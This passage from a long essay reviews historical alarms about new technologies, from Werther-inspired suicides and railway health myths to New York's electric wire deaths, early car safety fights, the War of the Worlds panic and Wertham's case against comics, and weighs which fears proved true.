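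There is much better evidence that news reports of real suicides can lead to more. The sociologist David Phillips found in 1974 that suicides increased after the *New York Times* published stories about them, and he named this the Werther effect. He added that nobody had conclusively shown that people widely imitated Werther himself. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a 2021 review, counts 69 studies that found a positive association between media coverage and suicidal behaviour. A 2020 analysis that pooled the results of many studies found that suicides rose by 8 to 18 per cent after a celebrity's suicide, according to *The Impact of a Widely Publicized Celebrity Suicide* (2022). The pattern may be much older than television. Arendt, in *Reporting on suicide between 1819 and 1944*, found that Austrian newspaper coverage of suicide and the suicide rate rose and fell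 together, although a rise in suicides would also give newspapers more to report.

The evidence on whether fictional suicides lead to real ones is mixed. One meta-analysis found no overall increase in suicides after fictional portrayals, but it found some imitation of the method shown. In another comparison, non-fiction books about suicide predicted annual suicide rates but novels did not. Television drama may be different. Researchers reported an increase in youth suicides in the United States after Netflix released *13 Reasons Why* in 2017, and the World Health Organization published advice for film-makers in 2019.

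Eighteenth-century critics were therefore right that a story about a suicide can lead vulnerable people to imitate it, but they probably blamed the wrong kind of story. Pessimists Archive suggests that alarmed newspaper reports about *Werther* may themselves have caused some imitation, which is plausible, though no one can test it now. The archive also suggests that the Werther effect might be another case of blaming the media, but this is hard to reconcile with the research on news reports.

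### When a prediction comes true

Anyone who uses these cases in an argument from past panics has to decide in what sense the fears were wrong. Thamus expected people to rely on written reminders, and they do. The censors expected the press to weaken the Church's control over belief, and it did. Most people now think libraries and freedom of conscience were worth it, so they disagree with Thamus and the censors about how bad these outcomes would be, not about whether they would happen.

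People who grew up with books are not neutral judges of print's effects, because their approval could be habituation. Someone in 1520 who believed that souls depended on the unity of the Church would have thought its loss enormous, and learning that later generations were happy with the result would not have changed his mind.

Still, there are reasons to think people were right to change their minds. Literate people can still train their memories as ancient orators did, but few bother, so they evidently do not miss the skill much. The Catholic Church endorsed religious freedom in 1965 and abolished the Index the following year. Its acceptance of what it had once feared is better evidence than the approval of people who were never worried, though it is not conclusive, because by then the Church had lived for centuries in a world that print had helped to change. Later generations' approval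 also did not help the people who died in the religious wars or the witch trials.

An accurate prediction of a change that people later welcomed is evidence that people adapt to new technologies and often come to prefer the results. It is not evidence that most past alarms were false or exaggerated. Anyone who applies the point about adaptation to AI has to show that people would have the chance to adapt.

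## Railways and the telegraph

Warnings about early railways are easier to check than warnings about novels, because many were predictions about passengers' bodies. Collections of foolish old fears often include the claims that passengers would suffocate, that speed would drive them mad, and that women's wombs would fly out. Doctors and scientists did worry about tunnels, jolting and noise, but the famous versions of these stories are poorly documented, and at least one is probably a later invention.

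### Suffocation

The suffocation story usually features Dionysius Lardner, a popular science lecturer and professor at University College London. He supposedly said that high-speed rail travel was impossible because passengers would be unable to breathe and would "die of asphyxia". The motoring website Hooniverse reproduces the quotation from a California newspaper, where an opponent of a modern high-speed line had used it, and adds that there is no record of Lardner holding this opinion. The Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* gives the warning as being about passengers asphyxiating in tunnels.

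The tunnel version is more plausible, because locomotives fill tunnels with smoke. IFLScience quotes an older text warning that gas from the fuel would suffocate passengers in long tunnels. According to an old German collection of such remarks held by the Badische Landesbibliothek, the French physicist François Arago also advised against a tunnel on the Versailles line, but he was worried about temperature changes and exploding locomotives. Biographers of the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel say that Lardner expected a train with failed brakes to reach 120 miles an hour in Brunel's Box Tunnel, because he ignored friction and air resistance. The quotation about asphyxia may have grown out of a real mistake of this kind.

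People misquoted Lardner even in his lifetime. An American politician, Colonel Benton, mocked a scientist for publishing a book to prove that steamships could never cross the Atlantic. Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* discusses this as a charge against Lardner.

The fear of tunnels was exaggerated but had some basis. In 1944 a steam train stalled in a tunnel near Balvano in southern Italy, and carbon monoxide from the locomotives killed more than 500 people.

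### The Bavarian doctors

The most elaborate story is about Germany's first steam railway, which opened between Nuremberg and Fürth in 1835. Bavaria's medical board is supposed to have warned the king that steam travel would cause severe brain disease in passengers and onlookers, and to have recommended a high wooden fence along the track. According to Deutsche Bahn's *Planet Eisenbahn* (2010), the story spread around the time of the line's fiftieth anniversary in 1885. The historian Heinrich von Treitschke repeated it without a source in his widely read history of Germany in 1889, and nobody has been able to confirm it since.

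Deutinger (2012), in *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“*, calls the report a legend and describes what Bavarian experts wrote. In 1815 the engineer Joseph von Baader, who had qualified as a doctor, applied for a patent on a railway system. Three members of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences assessed it. One thought it would work but suit only certain districts. Another found parts of it cumbersome but wanted the state to support the idea. The third, Julius Konrad von Yelin, condemned its mechanical faults and its cost, although he had not been asked about cost.

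Baader later built a test track about 250 metres long in a palace park. Academy members watched a demonstration in 1826 and approved, but government officials concluded that railways would be profitable only in special cases. King Ludwig I preferred canals. The officials were too pessimistic, since the Nuremberg line paid a 20 per cent dividend in 1836, but their doubts were about money and had nothing to do with madness.

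Meanwhile, the legend gained details. Treitschke had written of brain disease and a high fence. Gizmodo prints a long quotation in which the doctors want to ban steam travel, the disease has a Latin name, *delirium furiosum*, and the fence must be at least six feet high. A few lines later, the article gives the height as 1.5 metres, about five feet. It also reproduces a 1920 engineering magazine that ridiculed the doctors.

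The story seems to have spread because each teller trusted the one before. A respected historian made an anniversary tale look reliable, and later writers could cite one another. It also circulated alongside other stories. The German collection that mentions Arago lists the Bavarian doctors with a pope who found railways detestable and an Austrian emperor who thought they would not last. A reader who recognises one of these stories is likely to believe the others. This creates a sampling problem for anyone counting past panics, because invented warnings are counted as false alarms.

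There is better evidence that Victorians worried about "railway madmen". History Facts' *People thought trains would cause "railway madmen"* describes an 1864 *New York Times* report about a passenger who accused others of theft and tried to jump from a moving train. Onlookers thought he had delirium tremens, caused by alcohol withdrawal, but other newspapers blamed such attacks on the speed of trains. Passengers were sensible to be afraid, because they sat in closed compartments and often could not call for help. From 1868 British law required long-distance trains to give passengers a way to alert the guard.

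People feared speed before there were railways. *Railway Adventures and Anecdotes* reports that the future Lord Campbell was advised to break his coach journey from Scotland to London at York, because several passengers had supposedly died of apoplexy (stroke) from travelling at eight miles an hour.

### Women's bodies

The claim about wombs has the weakest evidence. Mental Floss' *Early Trains Were Thought to Make Women’s Uteruses Fly Out* takes it from a *Wall Street Journal* interview with the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, who said that critics of early trains thought women's bodies were not designed for 50 miles an hour. Mental Floss names no nineteenth-century source. IFLScience and a science office at McGill University repeated the claim. In the internet forum thread *Women Traveling at 60mph Will See Their Uterus Fly Out?*, people who looked for a nineteenth-century source found only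 a reference to menstruation, and one concluded that the story was probably an urban legend.

The story about flying wombs may come from a real medical belief. *Auf falschem Gleis*, a railway history from the German publisher Verlag Regionalkultur, reports that some doctors blamed train travel for bleeding, miscarriages, colds, inflamed eyes and difficulty urinating. The story could be an exaggeration of the claim about miscarriages, but nobody has shown that it is.

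It is also doubtful that these medical fears amounted to widespread alarm. Harrington finds in *The Neuroses of the Railway* that opponents of railways commonly regarded them as unnatural. But according to Verlag Regionalkultur's history, medical objections had hardly any influence on German decision-makers, and thirteen railway companies easily sold their shares between 1835 and 1837. Hehl writes in *Eisenbahnfieber und Länderbahn-Herrlichkeit* that Germans built about 2,000 kilometres of line in the ten years after 1835.

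In Britain, excessive enthusiasm for railways probably did more harm than excessive fear of them. Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters were among the investors in the Railway Mania of the 1840s, a boom that ended in one of the greatest financial crashes in history. Odlyzko argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) that reliable figures available at the time showed there would not be enough demand for the new lines.

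### Crashes, fires and explosions

People had good reasons to fear accidents. On 15 September 1830, at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, William Huskisson, a member of Parliament and former minister, got off his train to speak to the Duke of Wellington. The locomotive *Rocket* approached on the next track. Huskisson tried to climb into the duke's carriage, but the door swung out and *Rocket* ran over his leg. He died that evening. The line still carried more than 400,000 passengers the following year.

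Locomotive boilers could burst if the pressure rose too high. Safety valves let out excess steam, but crews sometimes held them shut. In South Carolina in 1831, a fireman annoyed by the noise of escaping steam held the valve shut, and the explosion killed him. Engineers already knew about this danger. The rules for the 1829 trials that made *Rocket* famous required a second safety valve out of the driver's reach.

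On 8 May 1842 an axle broke on the leading locomotive of a crowded train returning to Paris from Versailles. The carriages ran into the wreck and caught fire. The railway had locked the doors to stop passengers from getting out at the wrong moment, and more than 50 people died. French railways then stopped locking passengers in.

Experts also worried about collisions. The mathematician Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating machines, suggested safety improvements in his memoirs. In the chapter *Railways* (Standard Ebooks), he also describes how he was lucky not to collide with Brunel, who was on another engine on the same line.

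Ordinary passengers may have been more frightened than they admitted. A Victorian magazine writer, in an article available on Dickens Journals Online, suspected that travellers kept quiet about sparks and burning smells because they did not want to look foolish if nothing happened. They complained only after an accident. A collection of printed warnings would miss such fears.

### How trains became safer

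From 1840, British government inspectors examined new railway lines and investigated accidents. They could recommend changes, but companies often objected to the cost.

On early railways, a signalman let each train go a fixed number of minutes after the one before. If the first train had broken down, the driver of the second had to see it and stop. Block signalling divides the line into sections and allows only one train into each at a time. Before sending a train on, the signalman checks by telegraph that the section ahead is empty.

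Braking was another problem on early trains. The driver could brake only the engine, while guards worked hand brakes on some of the carriages. Continuous brakes let the driver slow every carriage at once. Automatic continuous brakes also come on if the train breaks in two.

On 12 June 1889, a Sunday school excursion train stalled on a steep hill near Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew decided to take the front half ahead and come back for the rest. The train had continuous brakes, but they were not automatic, so uncoupling the carriages released the brakes on the rear half. A hand brake and some stones could not hold it. It ran back down the hill into a train that had left about twenty minutes after the first, and 80 people died, many of them children. Automatic brakes would have held the carriages, and block signalling would have kept the second train off that stretch of line. Within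 three months Parliament gave the government power to make both compulsory on passenger lines, along with interlocking, which stops a signalman from setting signals and points that conflict.

By the government's count, train accidents in Britain and Ireland killed more than 80 passengers in 1874 and none in 1901. These are single years, and one rare disaster can greatly change a year's total. In 1915, more than 200 people died at Quintinshill in Scotland after signalmen forgot about a stationary train. Many companies had also adopted the new equipment before 1889, so the Act was not solely responsible for the decline. But each device prevented a known kind of accident, and together they probably saved many lives. Safety regulation is therefore one reason an alarm can end.

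The public worried much less about railway workers, although nearly 800 of them died at work in 1874 and about 500 a year still did around 1900.

### Railway spine

Some passengers walked away from a train crash apparently unhurt but later became too ill to work. In 1866 John Eric Erichsen, a London surgeon, gave six lectures on such cases and published them as *On Railway and Other Injuries of the Nervous System*. He argued that a violent jolt could damage the spinal cord without leaving a visible wound. The condition became known as "railway spine".

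Other doctors thought the cause was fright. Hektoen International, a medical history journal, recounts the case of a railway employee who collapsed because he believed a train had run over his foot, when the wheel had only taken the heel off his boot. A nineteenth-century writer quoted by American Heritage blamed both the force of the crash and the victims' helplessness and fear.

The answer mattered because injured passengers could sue. Red, in *Some Comments upon Erichsen’s “Concussion of the Spine”* (1895), wrote that Erichsen's book owed its fame mainly to damages suits, and that railway surgeons thought it taught dishonest people which symptoms to fake. The surgeons had a financial interest too. *Railway Spine*, an 1894 editorial in a Texas medical journal, found it plausible that the surgeons' American association existed to destroy belief in the condition. German critics had similar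 doubts about company doctors. Hörnemann, writing for a railway museum, is sceptical of a railway's own physician who found that its drivers and firemen were mostly in excellent health and putting on weight.

Later doctors mostly abandoned Erichsen's theory of spinal damage, but the patients were not necessarily pretending. In *Railway Spine and Litigation Symptoms* (1898), the railway surgeon Grant thought fear played a large part in these cases. Another American article, *Traumatic Neuroses*, pointed out that the same illness could follow accidents that did not involve trains. According to Hektoen International, the dispute returned in the First World War, when doctors at first suspected that exploding shells had caused tiny injuries in the brains of soldiers with "shell shock". The modern diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder dates from 1980.

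Erichsen was therefore probably wrong about the cause of many of these illnesses, but he was right that a crash could disable someone without leaving an obvious wound. The railway companies made the opposite mistake by treating the lack of a wound as a sign of fraud.

### The telegraph

The telegraph, which made block signalling possible, also had critics. In *Walden* (1854), Henry David Thoreau wrote that Maine and Texas might have nothing important to say to each other. He expected the first news through an Atlantic cable to be that a princess had whooping cough. When the first cable opened in August 1858, the *New York Times* complained that telegraphic news was superficial and too fast for the truth. The cable failed within weeks, and a lasting one followed in 1866.

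Thoreau was right that people would send trivial messages by telegraph, but they also sent useful ones. Merchants could compare prices on both sides of the Atlantic within a day, and cotton prices in Liverpool and New York moved closer together.

The worry about false news had some basis. In autumn 1854, newspapers in London and Paris announced that Sevastopol, the Russian port under attack in the Crimean War, had fallen. The report had travelled partly by telegraph, and the city held out for almost another year. In 1864, two New York papers printed a forged dispatch in which President Lincoln called for 400,000 more soldiers. The price of gold jumped because investors took it to mean that the Civil War was going badly. The forgers had delivered the dispatch by messenger, but made it look like the telegraphic copy that newspapers received every night. Other editors became suspicious and checked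 before printing it. The telegraph also helped people correct false reports quickly, although a correction could not undo trades already made.

The complaint about speed is harder to judge. In 1868 the New York businessman William E. Dodge described a merchant who goes home hoping to forget about work, but a telegram from London interrupts his dinner with an order for flour from San Francisco. Such interruptions were already happening then, and they still happen. People stopped complaining about the telegraph largely because they got used to it, and they later made the same complaint about the telephone and email.

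## Electric wires and motor cars: alarms about real deaths

By the 1880s, telegraph wires in New York hung next to electric lighting wires that could kill. The Brush Electric Light Company began lighting parts of Manhattan in 1880 with arc lamps, in which current jumps a gap between two carbon rods. Each lamp gave as much light as four or five gas lamps, and by 1886 the city's streets had more than 1,500 of them, according to a CUNY history site. Companies wired many lamps into one long circuit, which often required 2,000 volts or more.

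NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid* describes a tangle of poorly insulated telegraph, telephone, police, fire and lighting wires, along with dead wires that nobody had taken down. One resident complained that the telegraph and telephone companies had taken over the clothes poles on the roof. A telegraph wire normally carries too little current to hurt anyone. But if it touches a lighting wire with worn insulation, it can carry the lighting current for several streets, and a lineman who picks it up cannot tell that it is dangerous.

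### The death of John Feeks

John Feeks, a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union, was working among the wires near the city's courthouse on 11 October 1889 when a current killed him in front of a lunchtime crowd. His body hung in the wires. The *New York Times*, quoted by History News Network, reported blue flames coming from his mouth and nostrils.

Later that month Harold Brown wrote to Thomas Edison, listing five people besides Feeks whom electric current had killed in New York since 8 September. One was a fruit dealer, so the danger extended beyond linemen.

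Some of the public reaction was excessive. h2g2's *The Accidental Electrocution of John Feeks* reports that people were afraid to touch doorbells or put keys in their locks, and that some threw out their telephones. Fearing a telephone was less silly than fearing a door key, because telephone wires ran through the same tangle as the lighting wires.

By 1887 city rules already required companies to move their wires into underground conduits, which New Yorkers called subways, but the work was slow. After one death in 1889, a coroner's report called the overhead wires "a constant danger to life" and urged the authorities to bury them. Mayor Hugh Grant proposed removing all badly insulated wires at once, but the Board of Electrical Control did not adopt the motion. Grant replied that to prevent a death he "would not care if all the electric lights in the city stopped". On 14 October, three days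 after Feeks died, the arc lights went out on Grant's orders.

The companies fought the removals in court. In February 1890 a newspaper item headed *Electric Lighting* described New York's public electric lighting as having "utterly collapsed", but the lighting recovered. As workers finished each stretch of conduit, the board ordered the companies to take down the poles and wires above it.

### Edison and alternating current

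Feeks's death was useful to Thomas Edison, who was losing a commercial fight with George Westinghouse. Edison's stations supplied direct current, which flows one way, at low voltage through underground cables. Westinghouse sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. According to an interview on Pocket, Westinghouse sold about 45,000 lights in one October, while Edison sold 44,000 in the whole year.

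Alternating current was cheaper to distribute because transformers could change its voltage. The power a wire delivers is the voltage multiplied by the current, while the power it wastes as heat is proportional to the square of the current. Raising the voltage from 100 to 1,000 delivers the same power with a tenth of the current and wastes a hundredth as much heat in the same wire. A transformer can then lower the voltage before the wire enters a house. Transformers don't work with direct current, which Edison used, so he had no practical way to change the voltage and needed thick copper cables and a power station every mile or so.

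Edison's side therefore attacked the voltage. The Edison Electric Light Company reprinted reports of gruesome deaths from alternating current in a pamphlet called *A Warning*. Brown, an electrical engineer, used alternating current to kill animals in public. In 1888 he killed a 76-pound Newfoundland dog in front of an audience at Columbia College, as Good recounts in *1888*. That December Westinghouse wrote to the *New York Post* to protest about an experiment Brown had carried out in Edison's laboratory. He complained that the paper's coverage would injure "very extensive vested interests", which were largely his, and mislead the public.

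New York State then chose alternating current for its new electric chair. Edison opposed the death penalty, but he promoted the chair and wanted it to run on Westinghouse generators so that people would associate alternating current with death. In an April 1889 letter to Westinghouse's company, Brown cited the state's choice as evidence that the current was unsafe.

When Feeks died, the editor of the *North American Review* immediately asked Edison for an article. According to a telegram copied in Edison's letter to the magazine, by the following issue the public would "probably have forgotten too much" for even Edison's word to have its full effect. In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, Edison argued that burying high-voltage wires would only move the deaths into manholes and buildings. He wanted to prohibit alternating current altogether, and Pessimists Archive's *Electricity* quotes him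 calling alternating currents "as unnecessary as they are dangerous". Brown hoped for a legal limit of 260 volts. Sending the same power through the same wire at 260 volts instead of 1,000 would have lost about fifteen times as much energy as heat, removing most of the reason to buy from Westinghouse.

Edison was right that badly insulated high-voltage wires over a street kill people, and Feeks's death was evidence for this. But he was wrong that nobody could make alternating current safe enough to use. The New York deaths could not have established that claim, because companies also ran direct current at high voltage. An 1889 article in Public Opinion listed direct current at 2,000 volts and over as one of four classes of lighting current. Alternating current is somewhat more dangerous to the heart than direct current at the same voltage, so Edison's concern had some basis. But insulation,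 burial and transformers dealt with most of the danger, and alternating current now supplies homes all over the world.

Edison had a commercial motive for his warnings, as AI companies do when they warn about AI, but he did not simply invent the danger to sell lights. He had put his own cables underground in 1882, years before the scare.

Shells and Pebbles' *Wired Fears* (2024) treats New York's "wire panic" as an example of technophobia, or irrational fear of technology. It also discusses characters in an Italian story who blame the telegraph for a drought. The two fears should not share a label, because the New Yorkers had seen a man burn, while no telegraph is known to have caused a drought.

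### Children in the street

Cars killed far more people than overhead wires did, and the argument about them lasted much longer. Peter Norton is the main historian of that argument in American cities. His *Street Rivals* (2007) begins with Bessie Buckley, a Milwaukee schoolteacher who wrote to her newspaper in 1920 to ask whether streets were "for commercial and pleasure traffic alone". Most city people thought streets had other uses too. Pedestrians crossed wherever they liked, pedlars sold from carts and children played in the road. A driver who went faster than a horse and hit somebody was to blame.

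Norton said in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch* that about three-quarters of the people cars killed in 1923 were pedestrians, and that half of the pedestrians who died in cities were under 16. According to Streetsblog USA's *How Cars Won the Early Battle for the Streets* (2011), a widely repeated claim was that cars had killed more Americans in the four years after the First World War than had died in battle in France. The claim was about right, since federal figures give roughly 51,000 road deaths for 1919 to 1922, and American battle deaths in the war were a little over 50,000.

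Cities mourned these children in public. Lifesized City (2011) quotes Norton's account of Detroit in 1919, where bells at City Hall and the schools tolled on days when someone died in traffic, and teachers or police officers told pupils the names of the dead. In 1922, Baltimore put up a temporary monument to 130 children. Some cities gave bereaved mothers a white star. One newspaper cartoon compared the car to Moloch, a god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children.

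The authorities mostly agreed with the mourners. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes a New York judge who told his court in 1923 that nobody had "any inherent right to run an automobile at all". Juries usually sided with the pedestrian. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule that made people cross streets at right angles or on crosswalks.

This alarm meets several of the tests for a moral panic. It had campaigners, a villain in the "speed maniac", and much hostility. But it was not disproportionate, since the deaths were real and increasing every year.

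### Cincinnati, 1923

Cities already had low speed limits, often ten miles an hour or less, but police could hardly enforce them. Campaigners therefore proposed fitting cars with governors, devices that limit a car's speed. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour.

Car dealers and motoring clubs paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and in November 1923 voters rejected it by about seven to one. But the idea had serious support. When a magazine surveyed police chiefs a few years later, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them, though the limits the chiefs suggested averaged about 35 miles an hour.

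Norton thinks that this vote, more than anything else, taught the industry that it had to change what people thought a street was for. Its most effective tool was the word "jaywalker". A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. In 1915 the *New York Times* had called the term "truly shocking". During the safety campaigns of the early 1920s, Boy Scouts handed pedestrians cards telling them that they were jaywalking, and in a New York parade a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

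The industry also tried to influence newspaper coverage. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce sent reporters blank accident forms, collected the completed ones and sent back statistics about who was at fault. Before the first form came back, one of its leaders, George Graham, announced that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. Within months a New York traffic magistrate, Bruce Cobb, noticed that it had become fashionable to blame 70 to 90 per cent of accidents on jaywalking. Norton searched five major newspapers and found 119 articles using the word in all the years up to 1922, then 124 uses in 1924 alone.

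A coalition dominated by car interests commissioned Los Angeles's 1925 traffic code, which confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that bystanders would laugh at them. Other cities copied the code, and by 1930 most people agreed that a pedestrian who got in the way of a car was in the wrong.

Unlike Norton, other historians argue that Americans simply liked cars and rebuilt their cities to suit them. The Cincinnati vote gives them some support, since a margin of seven to one is hard to attribute to advertising alone, and Norton himself accepts that the *Los Angeles Times* may have favoured cars because its readers did. The two accounts are compatible. Many people wanted to drive, and the industry worked hard to shift more of the blame onto pedestrians.

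### Deaths and deaths per mile

Whether American roads have become safer since then depends on the measure. The figures below come from a Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) table, *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), and, for 2025, from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

| Year | Deaths | Miles travelled (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
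|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,870 | 85 | 21.02 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 270 | 14.00 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 3,026 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 3,132 | 1.38 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.10 |

Between 1923 and 2025, the death rate per mile fell by 95 per cent, but Americans came to drive about 39 times as far, so about twice as many people died in 2025 as in 1923. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates that 16,750 people died from January to June 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, down from 1.05 in the first half of 2025.

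The rate per mile is the right figure for someone deciding whether to drive to work. At the 1923 rate, the driving that Americans did in 2025 would have killed about 700,000 people, though they would surely have driven less. But the rate is a poor answer to Bessie Buckley, because a child who plays in the street travels no miles by car and gains nothing if drivers add millions of safe miles on a motorway somewhere else. Part of the fall also came from people giving up the street, since a road can have fewer accidents when children no longer dare to use it.

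The change in deaths per person lies between the two. The US population was about 112 million in 1923 and 340 million in 2025, so yearly deaths fell from about 16 per 100,000 people to about 11. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* shows that the rate peaked between those years, at 30.8 in 1937. An American's chance of dying on the road in a given year is only about a third lower than it was when cities were building monuments to children killed by cars.

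### The 1966 laws

For decades after the 1920s, safety campaigns concentrated on careless drivers and pedestrians. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that manufacturers knew how to build cars that protected people in a crash but chose not to. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader's life, and its president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966.

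That September, President Lyndon Johnson signed two laws. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars and made manufacturers tell owners about defects. The Highway Safety Act required each state to run a safety programme covering areas such as driver licensing and road design. The first vehicle standards, which applied from January 1968, required, among other things, seat belts and steering columns that would give way in a crash instead of impaling the driver.

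The death rate per mile rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, then fell to 3.35 by 1980. The laws don't account for the whole drop, because the rate had also fallen for most of the forty years before them. Deaths fell by 16 per cent in 1974, when fuel was scarce and the country adopted a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Still, federal researchers later estimated that vehicle safety technology, much of which the standards required, had saved about 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. This success for the alarm about cars came more than forty years after Cincinnati voted on governors.

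### Were the alarms foolish?

Collections of old fears often include electric wires and cars. Human Progress, for example, lists a complaint about the "automobile terror", early bans on cars, and people who preferred the abacus to the computer among its cases of pessimism.

The alarm about wires is easy to laugh at now because it worked, and visitors to lower Manhattan no longer see a tangle overhead. The alarm about cars faded even though the danger was still growing. Deaths rose from 17,870 in 1923 to 31,204 in 1930, the year by which Norton thinks the industry had won the argument over the street. People stopped treating the deaths as an outrage partly because they got used to them and partly because the industry had persuaded them to blame the victims. In a count of past alarms, both of these belong among the largely true ones.

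Electricity was plainly worth having despite the deaths. Cars probably were too, since they took farmers to town and patients to hospital, and most people who can afford one buy one. But hardly anyone in these disputes was proposing to do without the technology. New Yorkers wanted the wires underground, and they got both electric light and safer streets. The petitioners in Cincinnati wanted cars that could not go faster than 25 miles an hour. Showing that they were wrong would require comparing today's cars with slower cars in cities, rather than with no cars at all, and counting the time that drivers would have lost as well as the people who would have lived.

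It also matters who bore the harm. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* gives the government's estimate that crashes cost the American economy $340 billion a year. A country that keeps driving has in some sense chosen to accept that cost, but the children killed by cars in the 1920s made no such choice, and few of them ever drove.

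## Radio, comic books and television

Radio spread through American homes in the same decades that cars took over the streets. Americans owned about 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940, according to Orben, and by 1936 children in New York homes with a radio listened for one to three hours a day. Nobody could count any harm from radio the way cities counted children killed by cars, so people argued about its effects on nerves, sleep and character.

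A group of mothers in Scarsdale, New York, complained that radio programmes "shatter nerves, stimulate emotions of horror, and teach bad grammar". Time's *Mothers v. Curdlers* reports that when mothers and children voted on what they liked, the children chose thrillers, and one wrote "I want a blood-curdling murder". The Otago Daily Times' *Thrillers Ruin Children's Teeth* (1950) reports that a Melbourne dentist blamed exciting serials for bad teeth, but one dentist's opinion is not evidence of a wider panic.

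Mary Preston, an American paediatrician, studied radio's effects on children more seriously. In a 1941 article in *The Journal of Pediatrics*, she compared hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 according to how much crime they heard on the radio and how much horror they saw in films. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted, and that many took in these dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Children who consumed more were more nervous and fearful, slept and ate worse, and had poorer general health.

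This comparison can't show that the dramas caused the problems. Nervous children may have liked thrillers more, or children whose parents let them stay up late may have both slept badly and heard more radio. Preston also defined addiction very broadly, as a habit that children found hard to give up even though they dreaded the after-effects. Her test classed most children as severe addicts, so it was probably detecting an ordinary pleasure. A more informative study would have taken thrillers away from some of the children, chosen at random, and checked whether they slept better than the rest.

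Others feared that gangster programmes turned children into criminals. Children in juvenile court often said that the programmes had influenced them. But a study by Ethel Shanas, cited in *Classification of Educational Radio Research* (1941), found that delinquent and non-delinquent boys from the same rough neighbourhoods liked about the same kinds of programme. This suggests that a taste for gangster programmes explains very little about why some boys became delinquent.

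The people who dismissed these fears didn't have much evidence either. Dennis (1998), in *Chills and thrills*, found that most experts quoted in the press thought the thrillers were harmless, and perhaps even good for children as an outlet for their feelings. They relied on psychoanalytic theory, which hardly any psychologists had tested. Preston's worry about sleep has since gained some support, but the claim about mass addiction has not. In a survey described by The University Record (1999), students recalled films and television programmes that had frightened them when they were younger. About half reported disturbed sleep or eating, and roughly a quarter said some anxiety had stayed with them. Such memories are unreliable, but the finding is plausible.

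### The War of the Worlds

On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which told part of its story through fake news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. Newspapers reported mass hysteria the next day. In 1940 the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril gave these reports academic support in *The Invasion from Mars*. He estimated that six million people had heard the programme, that 28 per cent of them took it for news, and that 70 per cent of those were frightened or disturbed, which works out to about 1.2 million people.

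Campbell (2010) points out that Cantril did not distinguish between listeners who were "frightened", "disturbed" and "excited", though people feel all of these at a horror film without panicking. Cantril also did not estimate how many listeners acted on these feelings. According to The Daily Beast's *The War of the Worlds Panic Is a Myth*, the historian A. Brad Schwartz found that Cantril deliberately interviewed too many frightened people and ignored survey data from listeners who knew the broadcast was fiction.

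Socolow and Pooley (2013) argue in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* that almost nobody was fooled. A ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that evening and found only 2 per cent listening to Welles, as Freethink also reports. Nobody in those roughly 100 homes described the programme as news. About 27 million American homes had a radio at the time, and 2 per cent of them would be about half a million. If two or three people were listening in each, Welles's whole audience was about as large as the number of people Cantril thought had been frightened. The true audience may have been larger, because the company could reach only people with telephones and some listeners tuned in late. CBS commissioned its own survey the next day, and according to Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated War of the Worlds panic*, its executives were relieved at how few people had listened.

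It is less clear why newspapers exaggerated. Socolow and Pooley think newspapers wanted to discredit radio, which, as PBS's *The Legend of the War of the Worlds* explains, was competing with them for advertising. Schwartz doubts this because newspaper circulation was rising along with radio's popularity. Reporters may simply have collected a few dramatic anecdotes and assumed the whole country was behaving the same way.

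Some listeners were frightened, but the story of a panic was mostly untrue. Like the tale of the Bavarian doctors and the railway, the story lasted largely because a respected scholar repeated it.

### Wertham's case against comics

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) estimated that American comic books sold about 17 million copies a month in 1940 and 68 million in 1953. They cost ten cents, so children could buy them without asking their parents. By 1954 between a fifth and a quarter were crime or horror comics, and these were often extremely gory. In one story, a man's chair turns his victim into "a mass of oozing scarlet pulp".

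Teachers, librarians and judges had complained about comics since the 1940s. Their most prominent ally was Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who treated troubled children and published *Seduction of the Innocent* in 1954. Wertham argued that crime comics taught children how to steal and made violence attractive. He thought Batman and Robin encouraged homosexuality, and Superman gave readers "sadistic joy" in seeing people punished. He also believed comics did the most harm to normal children, while most experts worried, if at all, about children who were already disturbed.

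In 1949 the sociologist Frederic Thrasher criticised Wertham for relying on extreme cases, publishing no proper statistics and not describing the children with whom he compared his delinquents. The comparison mattered because more than 90 per cent of American children read comics, so about nine in ten delinquents would have read them even if comics had no effect. Thrasher concluded that nobody had shown whether comics contributed to delinquency.

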